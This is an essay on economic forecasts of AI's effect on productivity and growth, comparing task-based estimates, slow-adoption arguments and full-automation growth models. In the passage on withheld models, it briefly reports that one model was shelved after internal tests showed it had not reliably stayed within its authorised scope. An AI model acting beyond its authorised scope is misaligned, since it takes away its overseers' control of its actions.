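Acemoglu thought even 0.66% was probably too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. An easy task, in his sense, has a clear measure of success and a simple link between what the worker does and how well it turns out. Keeping equipment service records is easy, while interviewing credit card applicants is hard. On hard tasks AI can only imitate what people usually do, because it has no reliable way to find out what works better. With the help of a machine-learning classifier, he estimated that 73% of exposed work is easy. He assumed that AI would save 7% of labour costs on the rest, half the saving in the customer-service experiment. This lowers the TFP gain to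 0.53%. The 7% is a guess, as he more or less says, but it has little effect on the result. If AI saved nothing on hard tasks, the gain would still be about 0.48%.

If the capital stock grows in proportion to TFP, the 0.66% TFP gain raises GDP by 1.16% over ten years. With a stronger investment response, the GDP gain could reach 1.56%.

### Which assumption matters most

The formula multiplies its inputs together, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. Some inputs could plausibly change more than others. The table shows the result of changing one input at a time while keeping the others at their published values.

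| Changed input | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None (published estimate) | 0.66% |
| Labour saving of 36%, with the programming experiment included | 0.89% |
| 30% of exposed work worth automating, if vision costs fall by 10% a year | 0.87% |
| 40% of work exposed, as Penn Wharton assumes | 1.3% |
| 49% of exposed work worth automating, if data and computing are free | 1.4% |
| Labour saving of 100% | 2.5% |
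| 88% of exposed work worth automating, if one system for each task serves the whole economy | 2.5% |

The share of exposed work worth automating has the widest plausible range. The 23% assumes that every firm builds its own system. Svanberg and colleagues found that if one supplier built a single system for each task and sold it to everyone, automation would be worthwhile for 88% of the pay for visual tasks. Using that figure nearly quadruples Acemoglu's result. With the original 23%, even if AI did the affected 4.6% of work with no labour, the gain would be only 2.5%, because so little work is affected.

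Companies already sell language models in a similar way. Millions of customers share one model, so a bakery doesn't have to pay to train its own. The 23% figure is therefore probably too low for language models, but 88% is probably too high for any AI product within ten years. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that suppliers could capture more than a fraction of the market, because firms resist change, each customer takes effort to win, and many companies don't want to share the data a supplier needs to adapt its system to their work.

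In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, a newer study from the same MIT group, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) allowed a firm to automate part of a task and leave the rest to a worker. They found that it pays an individual firm to automate about 11% of labour costs in visual tasks. Putting 11% into Acemoglu's formula would halve his result to about 0.3%, but they found that the share rises sharply when firms across the economy use the same system. They expect much more automation to be worthwhile once language models, which can do many other kinds of task, are included.

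Changing several inputs at once has a larger effect. If 40% of work is exposed, 88% of that is worth automating and the labour saving is 40%, the gain is 7.5% over ten years, or about 0.7 points a year. This is more than ten times Acemoglu's estimate, but it would raise growth only from about 2% to 2.7%, far short of the 10% or more that Amodei considers possible.

### How similar methods give larger results

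According to Cunningham's collection, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula but read the research on each input differently. Their median estimate was 0.68 percentage points of TFP growth a year, or about 7% over a decade, which is roughly ten times Acemoglu's estimate. One study they cite found that an AI assistant raised workers' productivity by 14% in the first month and by about 25% after three months, which suggests that short trials can understate the gain.

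Aghion and Bunel also made an estimate without using information about tasks, by assuming that AI would raise productivity growth as much as earlier technologies had. The increase is 0.8 percentage points a year if AI resembles the digital boom in the United States around 2000, and 1.3 points if it resembles electricity in Europe in the 1920s. The weakness of this method is that the result depends largely on which earlier technology is chosen for comparison.

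The Penn Wharton Budget Model followed Acemoglu more closely. It used the same 23%, but counted 40% of GDP as exposed because it included all the work in any job where AI could do at least half the tasks. It also assumed that labour savings would grow from about 25% to 40% over the coming decades. It estimated that AI would affect roughly 10% of GDP. If AI saved 30% on that work and half of the possible users had adopted it by 2035, the gain would be 1.5%. This matches the group's published figure, though its full model tracks adoption year by year. The group projects that AI's contribution to growth will peak at 0.2 percentage points in 2032.

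Economists at the OECD assumed that AI saves 30% on the tasks it helps with, close to Acemoglu's 27%, so the saving explains little of the difference between their results. The OECD estimate of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year depends more on how many tasks AI can help with and how many firms use it. The economists also modelled the links between industries. When AI makes accounting cheaper, for example, every firm that buys accounting services benefits. But industries that AI barely improves can take up a growing share of GDP and slow overall growth.

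Goldman Sachs's forecast of 1.5 points assumed much broader effects. Its economists judged that AI could do tasks up to level 4 on a seven-point difficulty scale in 13 of 39 types of work activity. They estimated that about two-thirds of jobs were exposed to some degree and that AI could replace up to a quarter of current work. They excluded outdoor and physical jobs. Cunningham's summary doesn't list a test of whether automation would be profitable, which is the step that removes 77% of exposed work in Acemoglu's calculation. The report dates from March 2023, so newer AI doesn't explain its larger figure.

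These forecasts are not fully independent. Penn Wharton and the IMF study of Europe both used the 23% estimate from computer vision, and the IMF study also took its exposure and cost-saving figures from Acemoglu. The European Central Bank study used his framework. If the 23% is wrong for language models, several of the low forecasts are wrong for the same reason.

Of the estimates that use Acemoglu's framework, the one in Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) is furthest from his. Merali gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers a work task that took about 26 minutes on average, along with one of thirteen language models or no AI. People finished 8% faster for each year later that their model was released. If this continued for ten years, a task would take less than half as long as it does with today's AI. Merali projected the trend forward and calculated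 that AI could raise US productivity by about 20% over a decade, or 1.8% a year.

Merali's calculation multiplies 19.9% of work exposed by a productivity gain of 175% and a labour share of 57%, which gives about 20%. It has no factor for whether automation is profitable, because he assumes that running the models stays cheap. It also uses a productivity gain where Acemoglu used a percentage cost saving. A worker who becomes 175% more productive needs 64% less time for each task, and using 64% instead of 175% lowers the result to about 7%. Restoring the 23% profitability factor lowers it to 1.7%. Merali's experiment is good evidence that better models save more time, but much of the gap between his 20% and Acemoglu's 0.66% comes from the choice of formula.

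The experiment also gives reasons for caution about extending the trend. The gain in earnings per minute, including bonuses for quality, was $1.58 on analysis and writing but only $0.34 on tasks that required several steps with other software. Merali notes that participants could use only a basic chat window, so the second figure may understate what AI can do on such tasks. Newer models produced better work on their own, but people did not produce better work with them, perhaps because people stopped improving it once it seemed good enough.

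### What the calculations leave out

Most of these estimates leave out further progress in AI or include only part of it. Acemoglu's exposure figure allows for some new software, but he assumes that AI saves only as much labour as it did in the early experiments. He did test the effect of cheaper computing, and argued that it would be limited because programmers and data also cost money. Svanberg and colleagues give a stronger reason: the tasks left after the first wave of automation tend to belong to small firms or take up little of anyone's time. Costs therefore have to fall exponentially for the share worth automating to rise linearly. Li and colleagues add that accuracy becomes much more expensive as it approaches perfection, so it's often cheapest in the long run to leave part of a task to a person.

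Economists who expect diminishing returns can also point to evidence from real workplaces. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) cites a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, which found that adopting chatbots had only small effects on workers' earnings and hours. Time saved on a task in an experiment may never turn into extra output. But earnings and hours are an imperfect measure of output, since neither changes when someone gets more done in the same hours for the same pay.

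All of this assumes that AI keeps helping with existing tasks one at a time. A system that could take over whole jobs, including the coordination between tasks, might not need a separate investment for each task. The computer vision studies and the early experiments can't show how much that would save.

New products are a larger omission. Acemoglu and Penn Wharton both leave them out, though Acemoglu acknowledges that they were important to the gains from electricity and the internet. He gives three reasons for leaving them out. New products are hard to predict from data on existing tasks. AI companies were concentrating on automation and on making money from personal data, which he thought unlikely to create much useful new work quickly. And better uses of AI may need new institutions and regulations first. His 2024 judgement about companies' priorities could become outdated if they put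 serious effort into fields such as medicine.

Some new products may also do harm. Acemoglu illustrated this with a study of TikTok and Instagram in which students would pay an average of $53 a month to keep using the apps, but also $19 a month to have everyone they knew, themselves included, stop. He calculated from these figures that similar new AI products could appear to add 2% to GDP while leaving people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72% of their consumption. He called the calculation very speculative. It gives a reason to doubt that higher GDP would always benefit people, but it doesn't show that GDP would grow slowly.

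Acemoglu's estimate leaves out faster science, the omission that matters most for long-run growth, because he thought large advances of this kind unlikely within ten years. Korinek and colleagues' 2026 scenarios support him over a shorter period, since faster research adds very little by 2030 even in the extreme scenario. In 2023, Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek assumed that faster innovation would add a percentage point to annual growth, which is about fifteen times the whole annual effect Acemoglu estimated.

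Acemoglu's model excludes the most extreme possibility, in which machines produce output that becomes more machines, without limit, by imposing a mathematical condition that keeps output finite. He wrote that AI might conceivably transform the whole economy quickly but that there was no evidence of it so far, and he did not try to estimate the chance.

He also left out how few firms had invested in AI and how long firms take to reorganise around a new technology. Both would lower his estimate, which is partly why he calls 0.66% an upper bound. If the 23% is right, that is a reasonable upper bound on what early generative AI would save on existing tasks, but it does not apply to a much more capable system.

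### Revisions and official forecasts

The published revisions have not all moved in the same direction. Acemoglu's estimate fell slightly between draft and publication, and *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) still lists 0.53% and 0.66% as his figures. In that paper's own cautious case, AI raises TFP by 0.265% over a decade.

The OECD raised its highest estimate of how much AI could add to annual US labour productivity growth from 0.9 percentage points in its 2024 study to 1.3 in its 2025 study. In several other large rich economies, the gain could be as little as half the US gain, because the industries where AI is most useful, such as finance and computing, make up less of their economies and because their firms may adopt AI more slowly.

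According to Cunningham's summary, the IMF's 2025 study of Europe looks five years ahead rather than ten because its economists did not think Acemoglu's framework could capture AI's longer-term, transformative effects. They also estimated that if regulation halved AI exposure in the work it affects, it could reduce Europe's gain by over 30%.

The small productivity effect that Federal Reserve economists reported in 2026 is an assessment of the present and sets no limit on later growth.

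Forecasters usually add AI's effect to an official projection of growth. Baily and his co-authors started from productivity growth of 1.5% a year, which the US Congressional Budget Office projected in 2023. Such a projection can already include some of the gain from new technology, because official forecasters base it partly on past growth, to which computers and the internet contributed. If AI only replaces the fading contribution of those earlier technologies, productivity could keep growing at about 1.5% a year, with AI accounting for part of that growth rather than adding to it.

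## Can slow adoption explain the gap?

Economists in the 2026 survey expected AI to improve a great deal by 2030 without changing growth much. One reason they gave, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, was that the gains would spread late and unevenly. Such a delay is the main argument of several prominent writers on AI, including some who think very highly of the technology. If they are right, AGI could arrive in 2028 or 2029, as Hassabis expects, and US growth could stay near 2% for years afterwards.

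### AGI without a boom

The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that AGI is already here, yet he expects only modest growth from AI. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* reports that when OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, he said that if you know AGI when you see it, then he had seen it. But in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) guessed that AI would raise annual growth by half a percentage point, and wrote that none of his reasons involved pessimism about what AI models can do. His estimate was the same in June 2026, when New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) described a talk in which he expected growth to rise from about 2% to 2.5%.

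Cowen relies partly on history. North America has changed enormously since 1600, but its growth rate has seldom been far from 2%, even allowing for the Great Depression and several major wars. He admits he can't explain this, but he takes it as a reason to distrust any forecast very far from 2%, whichever model produced it.

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, expects AGI in about ten years, but he expects growth to stay at about 2% even when it arrives. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview, he told Dwarkesh Patel that he had looked for computers and mobile phones in the GDP figures and couldn't find them. The first iPhone, for example, had no App Store, and its later features reached people gradually. Karpathy thinks AI will spread the same way and its effects will blend into the existing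 trend.

Patel replied that the trend has changed before, since growth rose from about 0.2% to 2% a year with the Industrial Revolution. Karpathy was suspicious of the early records but said he had no strong opinion. He also told Patel that he doesn't expect a "fully general human in a box", because AI will do some things well and fail at others. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that he is partly denying the premise of AGI. That seems right, so Karpathy and Amodei disagree about what AI will be able to do and also about how fast people will use it.

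The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed the argument from slow adoption in most detail. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building useful products, and getting individuals and firms to adopt them. They argue that each stage has its own limits on its speed, so faster invention does little to speed up the later stages. They think this would hold even if AI research accelerated without limit, but in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

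Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a date for AGI means much. OpenAI's definition requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work, and whether it can do so depends partly on conditions outside the system. A medical researcher, for instance, needs permission to run trials on patients. An AI system without that permission can't do the researcher's job, however capable it is, and nobody can find out in a laboratory whether it would do the job well. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people could recognise AGI only in retrospect. They add that when AI makes some work cheap, people move to other work, so the set of valuable tasks keeps changing. Their account of adoption is the best support for a prediction of early AGI with slow growth, though for these reasons they don't make that prediction themselves.

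### What slows adoption

A firm can't hand over a job to AI until the AI is reliable enough. Karpathy calls getting there a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two, 99.9% is three, and each new nine takes about as much work as the one before. He thinks the team at Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there. At that pace, the four more nines needed to go from 90% to 99.999% would take roughly seven to ten years.

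Small error rates matter because they accumulate. If an AI agent gets each step right 90% of the time, and nobody corrects it, it completes a 20-step job without a mistake only about 12% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds about 82% of the time, and at 99.9% about 98%. In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote a paper proposing that developers measure AI agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind (Berkman Klein Center, 2026).

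Tests often fail to show how well a system will work in use. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health-software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. The tool had partly learned to predict sepsis from its treatment, because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect an infection.

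Other kinds of AI may not take as long as self-driving cars have. Patel suggested that developers of self-driving cars spent much of that time on basic perception and common sense, which today's models already have, so moving an AI agent into a new profession might be like moving a self-driving car to a new city. Karpathy wasn't sure how much the new models can do without further work. He thought that mistakes in important software could do at least as much harm as mistakes on the road, but that the problem mostly disappears where mistakes do little harm, as in a programmer's personal project. The need for reliability therefore delays AI far more in some kinds of work than in others.

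Firms also have to change how they work. Much of an organisation's knowledge is in its employees' heads, and AI can learn it only by doing the work and getting feedback. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this learning to happen separately in each industry, and sometimes in each organisation, partly because firms don't want to share sensitive data. They point out that the program AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing itself for a few hours, while a similar cycle of practice and improvement took two decades for self-driving cars because every round had to be safe.

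Some parts of the economy change slowly whatever the technology. Cowen points out that government and heavily subsidised sectors already account for a large part of GDP, and he gives university faculty senates as an example of how slow they can be. Slow sectors also tend to grow as a share of GDP, as they do in the OECD's model. Narayanan and Kapoor note that air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, even though the harm from not modernising it is obvious. Law can also slow change, since ten times as many good ideas for drugs will not produce ten times as many drugs unless regulators approve them faster.

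### How long earlier technologies took

Factories took decades to benefit from electricity. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, and the economic historian Paul David found that electric power had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years afterwards. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's account of his work, factory owners who simply switched to electricity gained little. The large gains came when they redesigned the whole factory around the production line, which also meant new ways of hiring, training and organising workers. Each industry had to experiment to find out what worked.

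Electricity raised growth after a long delay. Aghion and Bunel's comparison with Europe in the 1920s implies a gain of 1.3 percentage points a year, at the top of the range that most economists now forecast for AI.

More recent technologies have spread faster. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri estimated that technologies took an average of 44 years to reach a country after their invention, but those invented since the 1950s took only 7 to 18 years. These lags are an imperfect guide to AI in the United States. They are too long because they include countries far from where a technology began, but they also leave out the many years firms may need to use a technology well after it first arrives.

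Cowen expects AI to spread faster than electricity, which he says arguably took up to forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor are less sure that adoption is speeding up. A widely reported survey found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI within two years of the first popular product, compared with 20% who had adopted personal computers within three years. But these figures partly compare buying an expensive computer with trying a free chatbot.

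Patel asked Cowen what he would have told a farmer in 2000 BC who cited bottlenecks as a reason to doubt that growth could ever reach 2%. Cowen replied that he and the farmer would have agreed it was going to take a long time. They would have been right for nearly four thousand years, but the bottleneck argument gives no way to tell when growth is about to speed up.

### How much firms and workers use AI

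The same survey that found 40% of adults used AI in August 2024 also found that AI assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor report that this raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that workers got about 25% more done in each assisted hour. At that rate, AI would have to assist 40% of all working hours to raise productivity by 10%.

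Many people with access to better AI don't use it. OpenAI's "thinking" models reason for longer before answering and can solve harder problems. Yet almost a year after they became available in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter. Use rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose between models automatically. The low early use supports the case for slow adoption, but the later rise shows that a product change can sometimes remove a barrier almost immediately.

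Newer surveys show AI spreading steadily among firms. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of US firms using AI in the Census Bureau's survey rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, half of firms would be using AI in about five years. But these figures count firms that use AI for anything at all, and Korinek and colleagues' starting values imply that people did only about 1.4% of work tasks with AI in mid-2026.

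Large companies are further ahead. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of firms that reported any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this pattern, with wider use coming well before any clear benefit. The early part of a fast transition would look the same, because firms bear the costs of installing a system before they see the gains.

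The unused capabilities of current AI are large enough to matter by themselves. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick wrote in 2025, in a post quoted by AEI, a Washington think tank, that even if AI stopped improving, there would be a decade of major changes in medicine, law, education and coding as people learned to use what they had. Economic growth could therefore stay flat while AI improved quickly, and could rise long after progress in AI slowed.

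### Could AI install itself?

Unlike a steam engine or a computer, an AI system might be able to explain to a firm how to reorganise around it. Patel compares AI workers with experienced, intelligent immigrants, who find jobs or start companies without anyone having to plan how to integrate them into the economy. He told Karpathy that he imagines billions of human-like minds doing the same, and noted that places such as Hong Kong and Shenzhen had decades of growth above 10% by putting large numbers of capable people to work.

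AI could plausibly speed up much of the work of adoption. It could write the software that connects old systems to new ones, train staff and answer their questions. It could also help new firms, which have no old systems to replace. If so, an estimate of AI's adoption lag based on electricity's would be too long.

Narayanan and Kapoor are extremely sceptical that AI agents will become "drop-in replacements" for workers and make careful evaluation and integration unnecessary. For now, people do much of this work. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the farm-equipment maker John Deere, where they help fit AI into the business and work directly with farmers. Some of the delay would remain even with more effort or intelligence. To measure how often an AI system makes a rare mistake, a hospital has to watch it treat a large number of patients, which takes time however intelligent the system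 is.

The comparison with immigrants also assumes an AI that can already do a whole job. If a system does only 80% of a job, a person has to do the rest, and someone has to design how they divide the work. Karpathy expects call centres to work like this, with AI taking about 80% of the calls and each employee supervising perhaps five AI agents. Self-installation is therefore a good reason to expect a short lag after full AGI, but a weaker reason to expect one before then.

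AI companies have also begun to delay adoption by holding back some models. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that a new capability could reach hundreds of millions of users almost instantly, even if most of them ignored it. In 2026 that became less true of the most capable models. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Google announced Gemini 4 Argon with restricted access at first, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). A model can't raise customers' productivity while its developer withholds it, although it may still speed up the developer's own research.

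### How much delay can explain

Slow adoption alone can't explain a figure as low as Cowen's. If AGI took 20 years to spread and added half a point to growth in each of those years, it would raise output by only about 10% in total, which is small for a technology that can do most human work. If AGI instead doubled output over 40 years, the time Cowen allows for electricity, it would add about 1.75 points a year, more than three times his guess.

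Cowen's forecast therefore needs a second assumption, that AI's full effect on output will be modest for at least several decades. He makes it in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), where he argues that the stronger AI becomes, the more it is held back by the weakness of everything else, including energy, regulation, data, sluggish institutions and human stupidity. His argument concerns how much AI can add, so it would still apply if every firm adopted AI tomorrow.

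Cunningham's *Taking AGI Literally* applies slow adoption to a much more powerful technology. He defines AGI as able to do every task that any human can do, including physical tasks through a robot. He assumes that there are 100 million AI workers at first and that their number doubles every year. In his model, the economy's potential output, meaning what it could produce if it made full use of the technology, soon doubles every year too. He then assumes that actual output follows with a half-life of 20 years, so firms close about 3.5% of the gap between actual and potential output each year. He considers this a very conservative reading of Comin and Mestieri's work.

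If output starts at 100, potential output is 200 after a year. Firms close 3.5% of the gap of 100, so actual output reaches 103.5. By the fifth year, potential output is 3,200, and 3.5% of the gap is more than the original output of 100. Actual output reaches about 294, nearly three times its starting level. If firms close the gap continuously rather than at the end of each year, output still more than doubles by then.

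The same lag has a very different effect when potential output rises only once. If AI raises it by 30% and no further, closing 3.5% of the gap adds about 1% to output in the first year and slightly less each year after that. The table compares these two cases with one in between, where potential output grows by 15% a year, which is within the range Amodei considers possible. All three cases assume that 3.5% of the gap closes each year, and they leave out the growth that would have happened without AI.

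| Potential output | Rise in actual output after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Growth in the tenth year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 30% once | 1% | 5% | 9% | 0.7% |
| Grows by 15% a year | 0.5% | 9% | 43% | 7% |
| Doubles every year | 3.5% | 194% | about 70-fold | 98% |

In the first case, slow adoption fully reconciles a large technical advance with an ordinary growth forecast. AI adds about 0.9 points a year over the decade, within the range most economists expect. Karpathy's view may fit here, because he guesses that purely digital knowledge work, the kind someone could do from home, is only 10% to 20% of the economy. Automating all of it might therefore produce a similar gain.

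With 15% potential growth, slow adoption can explain modest growth for only a few years. AI adds an average of about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth over the first five years, a little above Goldman Sachs's forecast. By the tenth year it adds 7 points, and the rate is still rising towards 15%. A longer lag would postpone this, but as long as firms keep closing a fixed share of the gap between actual and potential output, actual growth eventually catches up with potential growth.

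Suppose adoption is so slow that firms would take 20 years to close half of a fixed gap between actual and potential output. If potential output doubles every year, this delays growth by only a year or two. Even if firms closed only 1% of the gap each year, output would more than double within seven years.

Cunningham's result depends on firms closing a fixed share of the gap however wide it becomes. The technologies Comin and Mestieri studied never opened a gap close to 32-fold. In the fifth year of Cunningham's example, firms have to add more output than the entire economy produced at the start, which would mean building factories, power stations and homes at a rate no country has approached. If an economy can only change so much in a year, the share it closes would fall as the gap widened, and growth would be slower. Cunningham answers a similar objection about regulation by arguing that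 with so much to gain, people would find ways round the rules or leave the places that imposed them. Air traffic control is a reason to doubt that large gains always overcome such obstacles, though the gains there were much smaller than the ones he describes.

A few years of GDP data would not settle whether potential output has risen by 30% once or is growing by 15% a year. In the third year, AI adds about 1 point to growth in the first case and about 1.7 points in the second. An ordinary recession or investment boom could easily hide the difference.

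## Growth models in which machines can do all human work

Economists who model full automation, in which machines can do all human work, usually find that potential output keeps growing fast instead of rising once and levelling off. In their models, the economy can invest output in machines that replace workers, so population no longer limits growth. AI may also do research that improves technology, including AI itself. In one well-known model, building more machines alone produces growth of 18% a year, even if technology stops improving.

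### When output can buy more workers

A firm today can buy more machines, but it can't manufacture more people. An accountant with a second computer gets a little more done, and a tenth computer adds almost nothing. Investment therefore brings diminishing returns, and long-run growth depends on the number of workers and on better technology. If a machine can do the accountant's whole job, the firm can buy the accountant along with the computer, and the tenth pair adds as much as the first. In the simplest version:

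output = A × machines

growth of output = share of output saved × A − share of machines that wear out each year

Here A is the output that one unit of machines yields in a year.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, used a fuller version. They divided human work into small tasks that need different amounts of computing. Adding up numbers in a spreadsheet needs very little, while walking over uneven ground needs a lot. Machines can do every task that needs less computing than a threshold, which rises exponentially. If there is a limit to how much computing human tasks need, the threshold eventually passes it, and machines can then do all human work. Korinek and Suh assumed this takes 20 years in one scenario and five in another, the range the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave for AGI in 2023.

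Growth settles at 18% a year in both scenarios, so the date of full automation affects only when fast growth begins. The 18% follows from four assumed numbers. One unit of machines produces half a unit of output a year, and a tenth of all machines wear out each year. The other two numbers measure how impatient households are and how evenly they want to spread their spending over time. Korinek and Suh's formula then gives a saving rate of 56%, so the growth rate is 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10 = 0.18.

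Few societies have saved close to 56% of their output. In the model, people do so because machines earn 40% a year after accounting for wear. If they saved 40%, as some East Asian countries have done, growth would be 10%. If they saved 20%, which is closer to what Western countries have saved, new machines would only replace worn-out ones and growth would be zero. The 18% growth rate therefore depends on people reinvesting most of what the machines produce.

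It also depends on human tasks having a maximum difficulty. Korinek and Suh ran another scenario with no maximum, in which machines take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Output then grows at about 2% a year, as it has for the past century.

Wages collapse in both full-automation scenarios. While some tasks still need people, automation can raise pay, because workers are scarce relative to machines. Once machines can do everything, no employer will pay a worker more than it costs to have a machine do the same work. The model's starting values imply that wages end up nearly two-thirds lower than they began. Cunningham gives a fall of about 85%, presumably from the peak that wages reach first. The collapse comes before automation is complete, after about three years in the five-year scenario, because displaced workers compete for the few tasks left. Nobody is unemployed in this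 model.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, reviewed three arguments for growth of 30% a year or more and nine objections. For one of these arguments they worked out how cheap an AI worker would have to be. They assumed that AI is as productive as the average American worker, that technology does not improve, and that wear is small enough to ignore. Growth then exceeds 30% a year if:

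cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

The cost estimate is based on the human brain. If a brain performs about a million billion operations a second, the computing needed to match it would cost about $15,000 at the prices of the time. A saving rate of 20% would then be enough.

The same saving rate gives zero growth in Korinek and Suh's model because they assumed much less productive machines than Erdil and Besiroglu did. To grow by 30% a year while saving 20% of its output, an economy needs each dollar of capital to yield $1.50 of output a year. Korinek and Suh assumed 50 cents, and they also allowed for machines wearing out.

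The $15,000 figure is very uncertain. Some estimates of the brain's computing power are ten times higher, which would raise the cost to $150,000, and people would have to save their entire income. The figure also leaves out robot bodies. Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial robots that cost about $100,000 each, and adding one to every AI worker would raise the required saving rate to over 80%. Many AI workers would not need a robot, though, and the price of computing has been halving about every two and a half years. The condition may therefore be much easier to meet by the time AI can do all this work.

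### Chips, building time and natural resources

Erdil and Besiroglu also argued that growth could pass 30% for a time before automation is complete. Suppose AI makes nine-tenths of tasks almost free and people move to the remaining tenth. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, output rises 100-fold. Growth would be explosive unless that increase took much longer than a decade. They trust this argument less than their others, partly because it assumes almost unlimited AI labour. When they wrote, all the world's computing hardware could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the US labour force. But if computing capacity triples every year, as Amodei estimates, that limit rises ninefold in two years.

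*GATE* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI, presents a model that includes the time and cost of building chips. In the model, investment produces computing power, which determines how many kinds of task AI can do and how many digital workers are available to do them. These workers raise output, and part of that output is spent on more chips. The researchers assumed that enough computing power will eventually automate every task. They also assumed that an imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to make people as well off as possible over time. The model calculates investment, the pace of automation and economic growth.

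Building quickly costs extra in GATE:

cost of expansion = new machines + a × (new machines)² ÷ (2 × existing machines)

The number *a* is roughly how many years it takes to double the stock of machines without serious extra cost. If *a* is 2, expanding the stock by 10% in a year costs 10% more than the normal price of the added machines, and doubling it in a year costs twice the normal price. The extra cost slows growth but does not stop it.

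At the model's default settings, world growth reaches about 30% a year by 2035. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth can exceed 20% once AI can do 30% of tasks, and passes 30% when AI can do between half and 70% of them. They had not expected such large effects so early. They then added three obstacles: AI developers receive only part of the benefit of their research, investors are unsure how far automation can go, and displaced workers cannot move to other tasks. Growth was still 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it passed 30% around full automation.

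Potlogea and Ho don't believe the default path, because it has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely. The planner would also have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output and 50 times the $500 billion planned for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. Actual investment was lower, so the real economy left the default path in its first year. With the obstacles to research and investment included, the planner would still have invested about 15% of world output. Potlogea and Ho take this as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, because AI might replace much of the labour that employers worldwide pay for. They also accept that investors may know of problems that the model leaves out.

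GATE also has no delay between AI becoming able to do a task and firms using it. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would postpone the boom in the model, perhaps by years. GATE also doesn't model robotics separately, although physical work may be harder to automate. But it leaves out any effect of AI on general productivity, including faster research outside AI, which would raise growth.

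Land, minerals and energy could limit growth even if chips did not. Korinek and Suh tested this by giving a fixed natural resource a 10% share of output. Growth eventually stops in this version because saving cannot produce more of the resource. But each doubling of machines lowers the return on the next machine by only about 7%, so the economy could double many times before growth stopped. The limit would matter much sooner if machines were a poor substitute for the resource. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that people who cite physical limits seldom calculate how much growth those limits would still allow. A limit that stops growth after the economy has become a hundred times larger is no reason to expect 2% growth in the next decade.

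### Choosing slower growth

People might not want the fastest growth their technology allows. Korinek and Suh considered a government that tries to keep wages growing. In the 20-year scenario, the government lets automation proceed for 14 years and then slows it. Wages then keep rising instead of collapsing, but the economy eventually produces only a small fraction of what it could have. Voters who live on their wages might well prefer this.

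Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation could delay explosive growth but is unlikely to prevent it. To prevent it, governments would have to cooperate worldwide for decades, even though each would have strong military and economic reasons to cheat. Enforcement would also become harder as training AI became cheaper. They point out that Britain tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting machinery. Smugglers evaded the bans from the 1780s until Britain dropped them in the 1840s.

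The British bans are a weak comparison for rules on using AI within a country. Britain was trying to keep foreigners from getting machines that its own factories were free to use. A country that requires a human doctor or judge has an easier task, because it can inspect its own hospitals and courts. Data centres are also hard to hide. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

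Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about an even chance that widespread automation and then explosive growth will occur by the end of the century, which is compatible with ordinary growth for decades. Erdil also expects 30% growth to take longer to arrive than it does in GATE, his own model.

### When AI does the research

Korinek and Suh's 18% and Erdil and Besiroglu's $15,000 worker are both calculated with technology held constant. If machines can do research as well, output can also be invested in better technology, and growth may keep accelerating instead of settling at a fixed rate.

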